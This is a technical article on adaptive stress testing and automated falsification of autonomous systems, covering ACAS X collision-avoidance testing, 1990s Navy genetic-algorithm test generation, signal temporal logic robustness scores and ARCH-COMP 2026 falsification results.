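# Adaptive stress testing and automated search for failures in autonomous systems

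## Searching for failures instead of sampling typical cases

Adaptive stress testing is one of a family of methods for testing autonomous systems, meaning vehicles and weapons steered by software. In each method, a program searches a simulation for conditions that make the system fail. The usual alternative is to run the system through many typical situations and count the failures, which works well until failures become rare. Engineers built search methods for Navy controllers in the 1990s, and later for aircraft collision avoidance and automated driving.

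Testers have to simulate dangerous encounters between aircraft, because real collisions are rare and can't be staged safely. Jet airliners now collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). The world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year, so that is one collision every eight or nine years. Flight tests can't supply the missing cases, because testers may not put two aircraft on a real collision course. While developing one recent avoidance system, engineers flew 279 encounters, all scripted to keep the aircraft safely apart.

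### TCAS and ACAS X

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on large aircraft tracks nearby traffic and warns the crew. The United States made it compulsory after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. TCAS gives two kinds of warning. A traffic alert points out another aircraft, and the stronger resolution advisory instructs the pilot to climb, descend or limit the current climb or descent, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. If both aircraft carry the equipment, the two units exchange messages so that they do not send both pilots the same way. TCAS chooses advisories using hand-written rules and straight-line projections of each flight path. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), uses a large table that engineers compute in advance. The table assigns each advisory a penalty in each situation,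 based on the risk of collision and the nuisance of needless alerts, and in flight the unit issues the advisory with the lowest penalty. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners. The American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard in 2018, but airlines do not have to carry it, and The Air Current reported in 2026 that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not committed to requiring it.

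### What random testing costs

The simplest way to test such a system in simulation is Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing thousands of encounters at random from a statistical model of real traffic, running them all and counting the failures. The failure usually counted is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of one such study by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which used 5,956,128 encounters from a model fitted to American radar data. The probability of an NMAC was 1.744 in 10,000 with ACAS Xa, or about one encounter in 5,700, and 2.179 in 10,000 with TCAS.

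If a single run fails with probability $p$, then $N$ independent runs all pass with probability $(1-p)^N$. A thousand random encounters would therefore include no NMAC 84% of the time, and the tester would learn almost nothing. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, $N$ has to be about $3/p$. Measuring the failure rate takes far more runs, because the relative error of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of failures seen. An error of 10% requires about a hundred failures.

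| Probability of failure per run | Chance that 1,000 runs all pass | Runs for a 95% chance of one failure | Runs to measure the rate within about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.744 in 10,000 (ACAS Xa) | 84% | 17,200 | 570,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 30 million | 1 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999% | 3 billion | 100 billion |

The first row is practical for a program as light as a table lookup. Even so, showing that ACAS Xa has fewer NMACs than TCAS, by a margin of two standard errors, would take around 830,000 independent encounters for each system. The method starts to become impractical at one failure in ten million. If a run takes one second of computing, 30 million runs keep a processor busy for almost a year and probably find only a handful of failures, perhaps just one. A driving simulator that renders camera images can need much longer per run. The runs also have to be repeated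 for each new version of the software. Tuning ACAS X took 15 months of alternating between evaluation and adjustment, and Katz and colleagues list the burden of rerunning the simulations after every update as one of the difficulties of that process.

Random sampling also wastes information from earlier runs, which the table does not show. It draws every encounter from the same model, no matter how close the previous ones came to disaster. If two aircraft miss each other by 600 feet in one run, a slightly later turn might have brought them together, and a search can try that variation next.

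A failure rate for an autonomous system depends on the assumed environment as well as the software. The figure of one in 5,700 applies to one traffic model. On another set of 100,000 simulated encounters, the same version of ACAS Xa had an NMAC in 1.9% of cases, more than a hundred times as often.

### The parts of a simulated test

The *system under test* is the controller, vehicle or weapon software in which the tester is looking for failures. A *simulator* computes, step by step, what that software does and what happens around it. In the ACAS X tests by Lee and colleagues, each step was one second of flight. A *disturbance* is anything outside the system that the search can set, such as wind, sensor noise, a fault or another vehicle's move. For ACAS X, the disturbances were the pilots' own commands, meaning the turns and climbs they would fly without an advisory. The *disturbance model*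 lists the possible disturbances and their probabilities. Engineers fit it to recorded data or, where data are missing, ask experts. A *scenario* is one complete run, determined by its starting conditions and everything that happens to the system during the run.

The *failure event* is the outcome that the search tries to reach, and choosing it takes judgement. Fewer than one in ten NMACs ends in a collision, by the estimate that Katz and colleagues cite, but testers still use NMAC as the failure event, partly because the simulator can then treat each aircraft as a point. The choice also determines which outcomes count as failures of the system. When an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, the airliner's TCAS functioned as designed, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. Altitude limits in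 the design kept it from issuing a resolution advisory so close to the ground. A simulation of that flight would have passed if the tester had asked only whether the software followed its specification, but it would have failed if the failure event had been the two aircraft coming too close.

Most searches need only *black-box access*, meaning the tester feeds inputs to the system and reads its outputs without using knowledge of its internals. Sometimes this is the only access available. The FAA gave Lee's team the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read. Shipbuilders face the same situation when suppliers deliver compiled engine or navigation models to protect their designs, which is the starting point of *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026). A large neural network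 is in practice a black box even to the people who trained it, because they can read every weight but cannot work out the network's behaviour from them.

A *policy* is a rule that chooses the next action from the observations so far. The ACAS X table defines one, and a search program can have another whose actions are disturbances. *Reinforcement learning* is a way to improve a policy by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward over the whole run. In a search for failures, the tester sets the reward so that it is highest when the system fails.

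### Any failure, the most probable failure, and the failure rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines three tasks that could each be called "finding out how a system fails." Let $x$ be the whole sequence of disturbances in a run, $p(x)$ its probability under the disturbance model, and $F$ the set of sequences that end in the failure event.

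- Falsification: find any $x$ in $F$.
- Most-likely failure analysis: find the $x$ in $F$ for which $p(x)$ is largest.
- Failure probability estimation: compute $P_{\text{fail}}$, the probability that a sequence drawn from the disturbance model lands in $F$.

Falsification suits an engineer who wants a bug to fix, and it doesn't require probabilities. Its weakness is that in many settings it can always find some failure. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. No driver, human or automatic, could avoid that crash, so finding it teaches the engineer little. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure instead, which gives such unlikely cases lower priority.

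Even the most probable failure can be a poor guide to the overall risk. A system might have one failure sequence with a probability of one in a million and a million others with a probability of one in ten billion each. The total probability of failure would then be about one in 10,000, and repairing the most probable fault would remove only about 1% of it. Falsification methods also tend to settle on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) puts estimation first, because a good estimate of where the failures lie and how probable they are also provides an example failure and the most probable one.

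Building that picture takes a lot of computation, for the reasons in the table. Importance sampling is the standard way to reduce it. The tester draws scenarios from a distorted model $q(x)$ in which dangerous disturbances are more common than in reality, then corrects for this by giving each failure the weight $p(x)/q(x)$. If the distorted model produces a certain sequence of violent turns a hundred times too often, each failure from that sequence counts as one hundredth of a failure, and the estimate is right on average. Choosing $q$ is hard. Corso and colleagues show that the ideal choice would draw only failures, each in proportion to its true probability, but the tester would already have to know $P_{\text{fail}}$ to construct it. A bad choice gives a few scenarios enormous weights, so the estimate varies widely from one batch to the next. In practice, testers improve $q$ in rounds using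 the failures found so far, so estimation also depends on search.

### Searching for a counterexample and proving that none exists

Formal verification is more ambitious and aims to prove that the failure event cannot happen. The engineer builds a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, then either checks every state the model can reach or derives the safety requirement as a theorem. A successful proof covers every scenario the model allows, including ones nobody thought of.

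Formal verification is difficult to apply to large systems. Whether a system can ever reach an unsafe state is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every system. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, conclude that this kind of verification is limited to relatively simple or specially constrained systems. Engineers who use it on large systems usually simplify the model or verify only a part. For example, they can prove that a small neural network used in place of the ACAS X table always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft fly level and the intruder is below. This is useful, but it covers only one component and does not prove that the two aircraft will miss each other.

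Falsification cannot prove that a system meets a requirement, but it can handle larger systems than proof methods can because it needs only a working simulator. One failing scenario shows that the requirement does not hold, at least in the simulator. If a search finds no failures, either there were none to find or the search was too weak. This uncertainty matters to practitioners. When Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked engineers at a car company which problems in testing automated driving mattered most, one of the two top-rated questions was how to argue that the testing of a system built as a single neural network is complete. Of the 17 relevant studies their literature search found on the two questions, 16 were about generating critical scenarios and one addressed completeness.

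Proof and search both cover only the behavior that the tester's model allows. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory. A proof that assumed pilots obey their advisories would not have covered that case, and the search by Lee and colleagues could not have produced it, because their simulated pilots always complied with an advisory after a fixed delay.

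For an airliner this limit is tolerable, because the missing cases are mostly accidents, and investigators can add them to the model after they happen. A weapon has to work against people who are looking for the missing cases. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), its directive on autonomous weapons, calls for testing that gives sufficient confidence that they will function "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An enemy who studies such a weapon also searches for whatever makes it miss, stall or strike the wrong target, and has no reason to keep to the tester's list of disturbances or to prefer the probable ones. The enemy may also field autonomous weapons, and some failures may then arise only from how the two sides' machines react to each other. Researchers in this field already call the program that picks the disturbances an "adversary",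 but it is unclear whether it can take the place of a real one.

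## Genetic algorithms that bred hard tests for Navy controllers in the 1990s

By 1994, two groups of US Navy researchers had used a *genetic algorithm*, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection that improves a whole batch of candidate solutions at once. At the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, the algorithm selected equipment faults that would upset a vehicle's controller. At the Patuxent River test centre in Maryland, it plotted the course of a hostile interceptor attacking a fighter.

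### How a genetic algorithm searches

The tester first decides how to write a test as a list of values that the program can cut up and alter. This is the *encoding*. For an unmanned submarine, one test might consist of a weak current, a sonar failure after 40 seconds and no other faults. The program then works in a cycle:

1. It creates a *population* of tests, usually at random.
2. It runs each test in the simulator and scores it. The worse the submarine does, the higher the score.
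3. It selects parents from the population, favouring tests with high scores.
4. It combines pairs of parents, a step called *crossover*. If the second parent has a strong current and a rudder that sticks after 90 seconds, a child might get the strong current, the sonar failure and the stuck rudder together.
5. It makes small random changes, or *mutations*, such as moving the sonar failure from 40 seconds to 43.
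6. It puts the children into the population in place of some or all of the older tests, and returns to step 2.

Each pass through the cycle is called a *generation*. The algorithm uses only the scores, so it works on a black box. It relies on the assumption that a test resembling a hard test will probably be hard too. Where this is false, breeding from the best tests is no better than drawing new ones at random.

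### Training controllers before testing them

The Naval Research Laboratory first used genetic algorithms to train controllers. *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition* (Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz, 1990) applied them to tactical rules in a simple flight simulator. *Using a Genetic Algorithm to Learn Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Schultz and Grefenstette, 1992) described a system called SAMUEL and its results on four tasks. Each member of SAMUEL's population was a complete policy, a set of if-then rules linking sensor readings to actions, so it could react to whatever happened during a run.

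In the missile task, an aircraft had to escape a missile that started out faster but lost speed whenever it turned. Each set of rules could use six readings, including the missile's range, bearing and speed, to select one of nine rates of turn. A set of rules scored 1,000 points if the aircraft escaped. Otherwise it scored 10 points for every second the aircraft survived, so a hit after 15 seconds scored 150 and a hit after five seconds scored 50. The algorithm could therefore breed from the better set of rules even when both had failed.

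| Task | Starting rules | Success at the start | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evade a missile | Random turns | 31% | 82% |
| Win a dogfight | Random turns | 40% | 83% |
| Follow a target without being detected | Written by hand | 22% | 72% |
| Cross a minefield to a meeting point | Written by hand | 8% | 96% |

Training took 100 generations for the minefield and 50 for the other tasks. In the minefield, an underwater vehicle that moved at random never reached its goal, so the researchers had to supply a few crude rules to produce the first successes. They also gave failed runs partial credit of $50/(50+r)$, where $r$ is the remaining distance to the goal. A run that failed 950 units from the goal scored 0.05, and one that failed 150 units away scored 0.25.

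The dogfight comes closest to a test of a weapon. The other aircraft had the same sensors and controls as the learner and followed fixed rules. The learned policy shows a way to beat those rules, so an engineer who had written them could treat it as a test result. However, random turns beat the rules 40% of the time, so the rules cannot have been very good. Analysts later applied the idea to the tactics of whole forces in simulated battles, under the name evolutionary red teaming.

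Learned policies can also depend heavily on their training conditions. SAMUEL learned its best minefield rules in fields of 25 mines. The rules still succeeded 91% of the time when the 25 mines drifted, but only 46% of the time with 50 stationary mines. A policy trained to defeat one set of dogfight rules might do just as badly against another.

### The fewest faults that do harm and the most a controller can take

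The laboratory's researchers turned this method into a test by keeping the controller fixed and evolving the faults it faced. In *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms*, Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong (1993) ran vehicle controllers through fault scenarios in a simulator while a genetic algorithm searched for combinations of faults that produced noteworthy behavior. They had presented the approach the year before at a conference on underwater vehicles, though the controllers in that work flew autonomous aircraft.

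They ran two searches. One looked for the smallest set of faults that degraded the vehicle's performance, and the other for the largest set that the controller could tolerate without a significant loss. In symbols, let $S$ be a set of faults, $|S|$ the number of faults in it, $J(S)$ the vehicle's performance when they occur, and $J_0$ the lowest acceptable performance. The two problems are then

$$\min_S |S| \ \text{ such that } J(S) < J_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_S |S| \ \text{ such that } J(S) \ge J_0 .$$

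Testing every combination of faults soon becomes impractical. With 20 possible faults, each either present or absent, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and running them all at ten seconds each would take about four months. If each fault can also begin at any of ten moments, there are more than $10^{20}$ combinations.

The two answers can look contradictory, because a controller might survive one set of six faults and fail with a different set of two. "Tolerates six faults" would then be true of the first set but badly misleading as a general claim. The controller might even fail with only five of those six, because faults can cancel out. For example, a speed sensor that reads too high might compensate for an engine that delivers too much thrust, and repairing the sensor alone would make matters worse.

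A genetic algorithm also can't confirm that it has found the smallest set of faults that degrades performance or the largest set that the controller tolerates. If it finds two faults that together degrade performance, a single fault it never tried might be enough. If it finds a tolerated set of six, the largest tolerated set has at least six faults but might have more. The harmful set is more useful for a safety case because it gives engineers a specific weakness to repair.

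### The Patuxent River interceptor

The Patuxent River group wanted to test software that advised pilots in combat. Its main example was the Pilot's Associate, a set of cooperating expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. In 1994 Davies, McMaster and Stark, in *The Use of Genetic Algorithms for Flight Test and Evaluation*, asked whether a genetic algorithm could run "in reverse" and produce the hardest cases for such a system. They wrote that nobody had used genetic algorithms for testing before, although their reference list includes the Naval Research Laboratory's 1992 paper on doing so.

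The researchers began with an abstract geometric problem, and the algorithm found the best answer after examining less than 2% of the possibilities. Next they used it to design the flight path of a hostile interceptor attacking a friendly fighter escort. The encoding listed the interceptor's thrust, roll, pitch and yaw at successive moments. The first experiments used five-leg paths and a population of 20. Later experiments doubled the number of legs and then raised the population to 100.

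At first the score was a distance, and smaller was better. The algorithm quickly found paths with excellent scores, but some went below the ground because the score did not penalize negative altitude. The group then took limits on speed and other quantities from a Jane's reference book, and changed the score to reward reaching a computed intercept point with the two aircraft on similar headings during the last leg. The paths became more interesting but were still simplistic.

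Another version of the score added the escort's "lethal cone", a 60-degree region in which the interceptor would be well placed to attack. The algorithm soon settled on moderately good paths and did not find the cone in the time allowed. According to Davies and colleagues, the search had learned that the interceptor must close on its target, but not yet how best to do so. They blamed how they had set up the problem. They expected a longer run to find the cone eventually, but their Macintosh II was too slow to make that practical.

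This was a trial of the search method more than of any combat software. The scores came from the geometry of the flight paths, and the paper reports no run against the Pilot's Associate. The interceptor was also a weaker enemy than SAMUEL's dogfighter because it followed a fixed list of control settings and would have stayed on its planned course even if the escort had turned unexpectedly.

### Keeping the tests realistic

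A tester can let the algorithm create an impossible test, such as an underground flight, and give it a bad score, as the Patuxent River group did, or reject the test before it enters the population. Davies and colleagues recommended rejection because it saves processing time. They also wanted testers to be able to mark parts of a test as "immutable" so that the algorithm would not change them. In their experiment, the tester could have fixed the long approach and started every run with the interceptor already close to the escort, so that the algorithm varied only the attack.

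These limits determine which failures the search can find. A ban on negative altitude is harmless because no aircraft can fly there, but a speed limit from a reference book is riskier because it is an assumption about the enemy. If the real interceptor is faster than the published figure, the search will exclude the attacks that matter most, and the results won't show that they were excluded.

### Weaknesses that give the search no slope

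Davies and colleagues noted that a system's performance may change smoothly from one test to the next, as the chance of a kill does with the attacker's position in the lethal cone. A slightly better attack then gets a slightly better score, so the algorithm can improve its attacks gradually. Performance may also have several separate dips, and the population of tests may gather in a shallow one and miss a deeper one.

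Abrupt changes are harder to find. The paper's example is a blind speed on a pulse-Doppler radar, which detects moving targets by comparing echoes from successive pulses. At certain closing speeds, the echoes match as if the target were standing still, so the radar filters it out. Tests at other speeds may not reveal this gap.

The lethal cone posed a similar problem for the search, because it affected the score only when the interceptor was within two miles of the escort. Seen from above, a 60-degree wedge two miles long covers one part in 600 of a circle with a radius of 20 miles. Until a path happened to end inside the wedge, nothing in the score indicated that the wedge was there. Davies and colleagues called such small, isolated targets "needle-in-the-haystack" problems and expected them to need the most processing time. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, a much later program for testing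 naval vehicles, looks directly for places where a small change in the test produces a large change in behaviour, instead of relying on a slope.

The algorithm's settings also affected the search. When each new pair of paths replaced the two worst in the population, scores improved quickly, but the search concentrated on refining paths that were already good. Replacing members at random sometimes discarded good paths, but in one run the paths changed drastically near the end and the score improved. For tests without a tight time limit, the group recommended large populations and either random replacement or replacing the whole population in each generation. When speed mattered more, it preferred a small population, replacement of the worst members and a rule against duplicates.

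As the population moves towards the worst case, the search loses the smaller failures it found earlier, which Davies and colleagues thought might be just as important to a tester. For example, a minor fault that occurs in ordinary flying may deserve repair before a catastrophic one that requires an extraordinary sequence of manoeuvres. Davies and colleagues proposed saving a snapshot of the population whenever its overall score changed significantly. In 1994 they had not yet done this, but planned to after moving the program to a faster Silicon Graphics computer.

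### Later searches for damage and fault sequences

Later researchers kept the basic method and applied it to more elaborate faults. Marshall and Trifonov used genetic algorithms to find hidden damage scenarios in a testbed for a naval ship's automatically controlled auxiliary systems. They then used another genetic algorithm to improve the design based on those findings.

The Patuxent River paper did not compare its algorithm with random (Monte Carlo) sampling, so it could not show that the added complexity was worthwhile. Betts and Petty made that comparison in *Automated Search-Based Robustness Testing for Autonomous Vehicle Software* (2016), using a simulated drone flying through an entryway. Each test consisted of the drone's initial conditions and a sequence of faults. They tried a genetic algorithm and surrogate-based optimization, which fits a fast approximate model to the results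 so far and uses it to choose the next test. Both methods found a harder single test than Monte Carlo sampling did, as well as a harder set of 50 tests.

Betts and Petty also tested every combination, so they knew how hard the hardest case was and could measure how close each search came to it. This is possible only when there are few enough tests to run them all. On a larger problem, a tester can still show that a search found harder cases than random sampling did, but not how much harder the undiscovered cases might be.

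## Turning failure into a number that a search can follow

A search can use earlier tests to guide later ones only if its score distinguishes near failures from runs that succeed by a wide margin. If the score records only whether a near mid-air collision (NMAC) happened, a run in which two aircraft pass 600 feet apart scores the same as one in which they pass 4,000 feet apart, and the search does no better than random sampling until it happens to find a failure.

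The search can follow *miss distance*, the smallest distance between the two aircraft during a run. It can start from the 600-foot run, make small changes and keep any version that brings the aircraft closer together. Engineers call this hill climbing, even when the aim is a lower number. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) make the same point in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, using a car that must stay below a speed of 120. A yes-or-no check cannot distinguish two runs that both obey the limit, but the run with the higher top speed is closer to breaking it.

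Miss distance covers a single condition. Most real requirements combine several conditions, and some set deadlines.

### A requirement in signal temporal logic

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. Take a vehicle that must "always stay at least 5 metres away; after an alarm, stop within 3 seconds". Let $d$ be its distance from an obstacle in metres, $v$ its speed in metres per second and $a$ the start of an alarm. If "stopped" means a speed of at most 0.5, the requirement for a five-second run is

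$$G_{[0,5]}(d \ge 5)\ \wedge\ G_{[0,5]}\big(a \rightarrow F_{[0,3]}(v \le 0.5)\big).$$

$G_{[0,5]}$ means "at every moment from 0 to 5 seconds", and $F_{[0,3]}$ means "at some moment in the next 3 seconds". The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and the arrow means "if ... then".

*Robustness*, written $\rho$, is a single number that measures how well a run meets such a formula. It is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if the run breaks it, and its size is the margin. These are the standard rules:

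| Part of the requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| $d \ge 5$ | $d - 5$ |
| $v \le 0.5$ | $0.5 - v$ |
| not $\varphi$ | $-\rho(\varphi)$ |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | the smaller of the two values |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | the larger of the two values |
| always $\varphi$ | the lowest value in the time window |
| eventually $\varphi$ | the highest value in the time window |

"If $\varphi$ then $\psi$" is treated as "not $\varphi$, or $\psi$". An alarm either starts or does not, so $a$ is $+\infty$ when it starts and $-\infty$ at all other times. The alarm clause is then $+\infty$ whenever no alarm starts, so those moments do not affect the minimum.

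In the two runs below, the vehicle starts 30 metres from the obstacle and the alarm sounds at 1 second. The brakes are weaker in run B.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, speed | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Run A, distance | 30 | 24 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Run B, speed | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Run B, distance | 30 | 24 | 18.5 | 14 | 11 | 10 |

In run A the smallest distance is 15, so the first clause has robustness $15 - 5 = 10$. The vehicle has from second 1 to second 4 to stop, and its lowest speed in that time is 0, so the second clause has robustness $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$. "And" takes the smaller value, so $\rho = 0.5$ and the run passes. In run B the first clause has robustness $10 - 5 = 5$. The lowest speed before the deadline is 2, so the second clause has robustness $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$, which makes $\rho = -1.5$, and the run fails.

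### How falsification tools minimise robustness

S-TaLiRo and Breach are two established falsification tools for models in Simulink, a widely used engineering simulation package. Both work in a loop:

1. The tester reduces the input to a few numbers, such as the throttle setting at seven moments, and a rule for filling in the values between them.
2. The simulator runs the model with one such input.
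3. A monitor computes the robustness of the run.
4. If it is negative, the tool reports the failure and stops. Otherwise an optimiser uses the scores so far to choose the next input.

Minimum and maximum rules leave kinks and jumps in the score, so the optimisers use only the scores, without a formula for the slope. Simulated annealing makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result, which helps it leave dead ends. CMA-ES draws a batch of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best of them. In Zhang and colleagues' experience, CMA-ES was the best optimiser in Breach.

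*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. Seven numbers set the throttle over 50 seconds and three set the brake. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, and the robustness is +0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, and the robustness is −0.21. A yes-or-no score would have rated the first input the same as one that left the car parked, because neither breaks the speed limit.

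### Results of the 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test or verify models of this kind. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest falsification results. Each tool had ten attempts to falsify each requirement, normally with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt.

Four of the eight entrants show the range of methods. ARIsTEO, an extension of S-TaLiRo, searches a fast approximate model and checks what it finds on the original model. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning and stopped at 100 simulations. ForeSee chooses which part of the requirement to try to violate, and GLLMPro uses GPT-5, a language model, to propose inputs. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those attempts. The inputs had a fixed format in which settings such as the throttle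 could jump every five seconds.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: car stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| AT53: car stays in third gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 10 (1.5) | 10 (1.7) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (1.7) |
| AT6b: if engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 s, car stays below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) |
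| CC2: gap between the last two of five cars always reaches 15 within 30 s | 10 (12) | 10 (11) | 10 (4) | 0 | 10 (1.1) |
| CC4: that gap always reaches 8 within 30 s and holds for 5 s | 0 | 0 | 8 (44) | 8 (523) | no result |

Random sampling broke 15 of the 29 requirements in every one of ten attempts, so about half the set can't test whether a tool is good at finding rare failures. Random sampling even beat ARIsTEO on AT6b. Guided search has an advantage on requirements such as AT1 and CC4, which random sampling never broke.

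No 2026 entrant found a violation of the requirement that a steam condenser's pressure stay between 87 and 87.5 for five seconds. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) records that a tool called FReaK, with a freer choice of inputs, had found one in all ten attempts, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK did not enter in 2026, and an engineer who saw only that year's results might have concluded that the condenser was sound.

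GLLMPro found a violation of AT1 in its first simulation, before it had any robustness value to work from. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues investigated this kind of success with their own tool. When they gave a small language model only numbered inputs and scores, it found a violation of AT1 in nine of ten attempts, after an average of 25 simulations. When the prompt included the requirement and names such as "throttle" and "speed", it succeeded in every attempt, after an average of 1.4 simulations. With a stronger model, the tool matched or beat the best 2025 entrant on 14 of 21 requirements. The benchmarks have been public for years, so the models may also have been trained on them. An unfamiliar system with uninformative signal names would be a harder test.

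The organisers declared no winner. Teams ran the experiments on their own computers, some skipped requirements, and some tuned their tools for each one.

### Mixed units and masked clauses

Run B has a robustness of −1.5 metres per second, although the vehicle's error was stopping 0.75 seconds late. If it had stopped in time but come within 4 metres of the obstacle, the robustness would have been −1 metre. The "and" rule compares these two numbers even though they have different units and are not comparable. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) acknowledges that a robustness value from mixed units has no direct physical meaning, and suggests dividing each quantity by its known operating range.

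When clauses use different units, one clause can also mask another. Suppose the obstacle in run A had been 9 metres closer. The vehicle would have stopped 6 metres away instead of 15, but the robustness would still be 0.5, because speed cannot fall below zero, which caps the stopping clause at 0.5. The distance has no effect on the score until it drops below 5.5 metres. Dividing speeds by 6 and distances by 30 raises that threshold only to 7.5 metres, so the search still gets no guidance over most of the approach.

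An "or" can also keep one clause from affecting the score. Two aircraft avoid an NMAC if they are at least 500 feet apart horizontally or at least 100 feet apart vertically, and robustness is the larger of the two margins. If they are 5,000 feet apart horizontally, the score is 4,500 whether they are at the same altitude or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of changing only the unit of a car's speed in a requirement that limited both that speed and the car's engine speed. Breach found a failure in 15 of 30 trials with the original unit, in all 30 when they divided the speed values by 100, and in none when they multiplied them by ten. The likely reason, described in *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017), is that the clause with the smaller numbers dominates the minimum, so the search tries to violate that clause and ignores the other. Dividing the car's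 speed by 100 happened to direct Breach to the clause that was easier to violate.

The remedy treats choosing between the two clauses like choosing between two slot machines. The program repeatedly picks one clause to attack, favouring the one where earlier attempts removed the larger fraction of the starting margin, but occasionally trying the other. Because a fraction has no units, the program can compare clauses whose margins are on different scales. On the same requirement, the method succeeded in 27 to 29 of 30 trials, whatever the scale. On a set of fuel-control requirements the improvement was small, from an average of 14.4 successes to 16.4. The method handles only two clauses at a time, and for an "or" it assumes that each clause is fairly easy to break on its own.

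ForeSee extends the idea to more complicated requirements. It found a violation of CC4 in eight of ten attempts but never found one of CC2, although random sampling did so after about 12 simulations. Evidently, choosing the clause first can also lead a search away from an easy failure.

Rescaling the final score is a simpler remedy, but it can also mislead. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives an example in which dividing by the widest range in the formula produces 0.02, which makes the run look close to failure when it is not. The paper instead divides by the range of the clause that determined the result.

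Deadlines need a different correction. A vehicle that stops one second after the alarm and one that stops after 2.9 seconds both have a robustness of 0.5. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) adds averaged versions of "eventually" and related operators, which give a run a better score if it meets its goal earlier. A search can then push the stopping time towards the deadline even while the vehicle is still meeting it.

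### Flat regions

Some quantities, such as the gear a car is in, change only in steps, so the robustness of a gear requirement can stay at a value such as 0.5 over a wide range of throttle settings. Even with its strongest model, the language-model tool of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues failed in every attempt on two of the four gear requirements in the competition set. For those two, the team behind another entrant, ATheNA, gave robustness no weight and used a score they wrote after studying the system model. For one requirement, this score favored throttle settings near 35%, 0% and 50% at the first three points.

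The format of the input may matter more than the score here. For one of these requirements, random sampling found a violation in one attempt out of ten under the competition's free-format rules, after 923 simulations. With inputs that jump every five seconds, it found one in all ten attempts, after about 20 simulations. GLLMPro also used jumping inputs and found violations of both requirements every time, while Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' tool used smooth curves. Sudden throttle changes presumably make the gearbox shift again too soon.

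Elimelech and colleagues search for failures without a robustness value. Their method makes small changes to a simulated environment, stores the variants in a tree, and uses techniques from robot path planning to extend the tree into unexplored regions. In tests on a car with a neural-network controller, it found failures with less simulation than the alternatives. Because it uses no score, it cannot stall where a score would be flat, but it has to rely on coverage or on whatever knowledge of the system the tester can add.

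Robustness depends only on the worst moment of a run, so two runs with the same worst moment score the same even if one is close to the limit throughout. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) proposes a measure that averages over the whole run instead. Searches with this measure found more severe violations. Each evaluation took 0.41 milliseconds instead of 0.34, a negligible difference compared with the time a simulation takes.

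### Scores that change when the danger does not

A car that creeps past a parked van with half a metre to spare has a smaller miss distance than one that brakes hard from motorway speed and stops two metres behind a lorry. The second car came closer to a serious crash, but a search that minimises distance would rank the first as closer to failure. Scoring the time left before a collision at the current closing speed would rank the two cases correctly.

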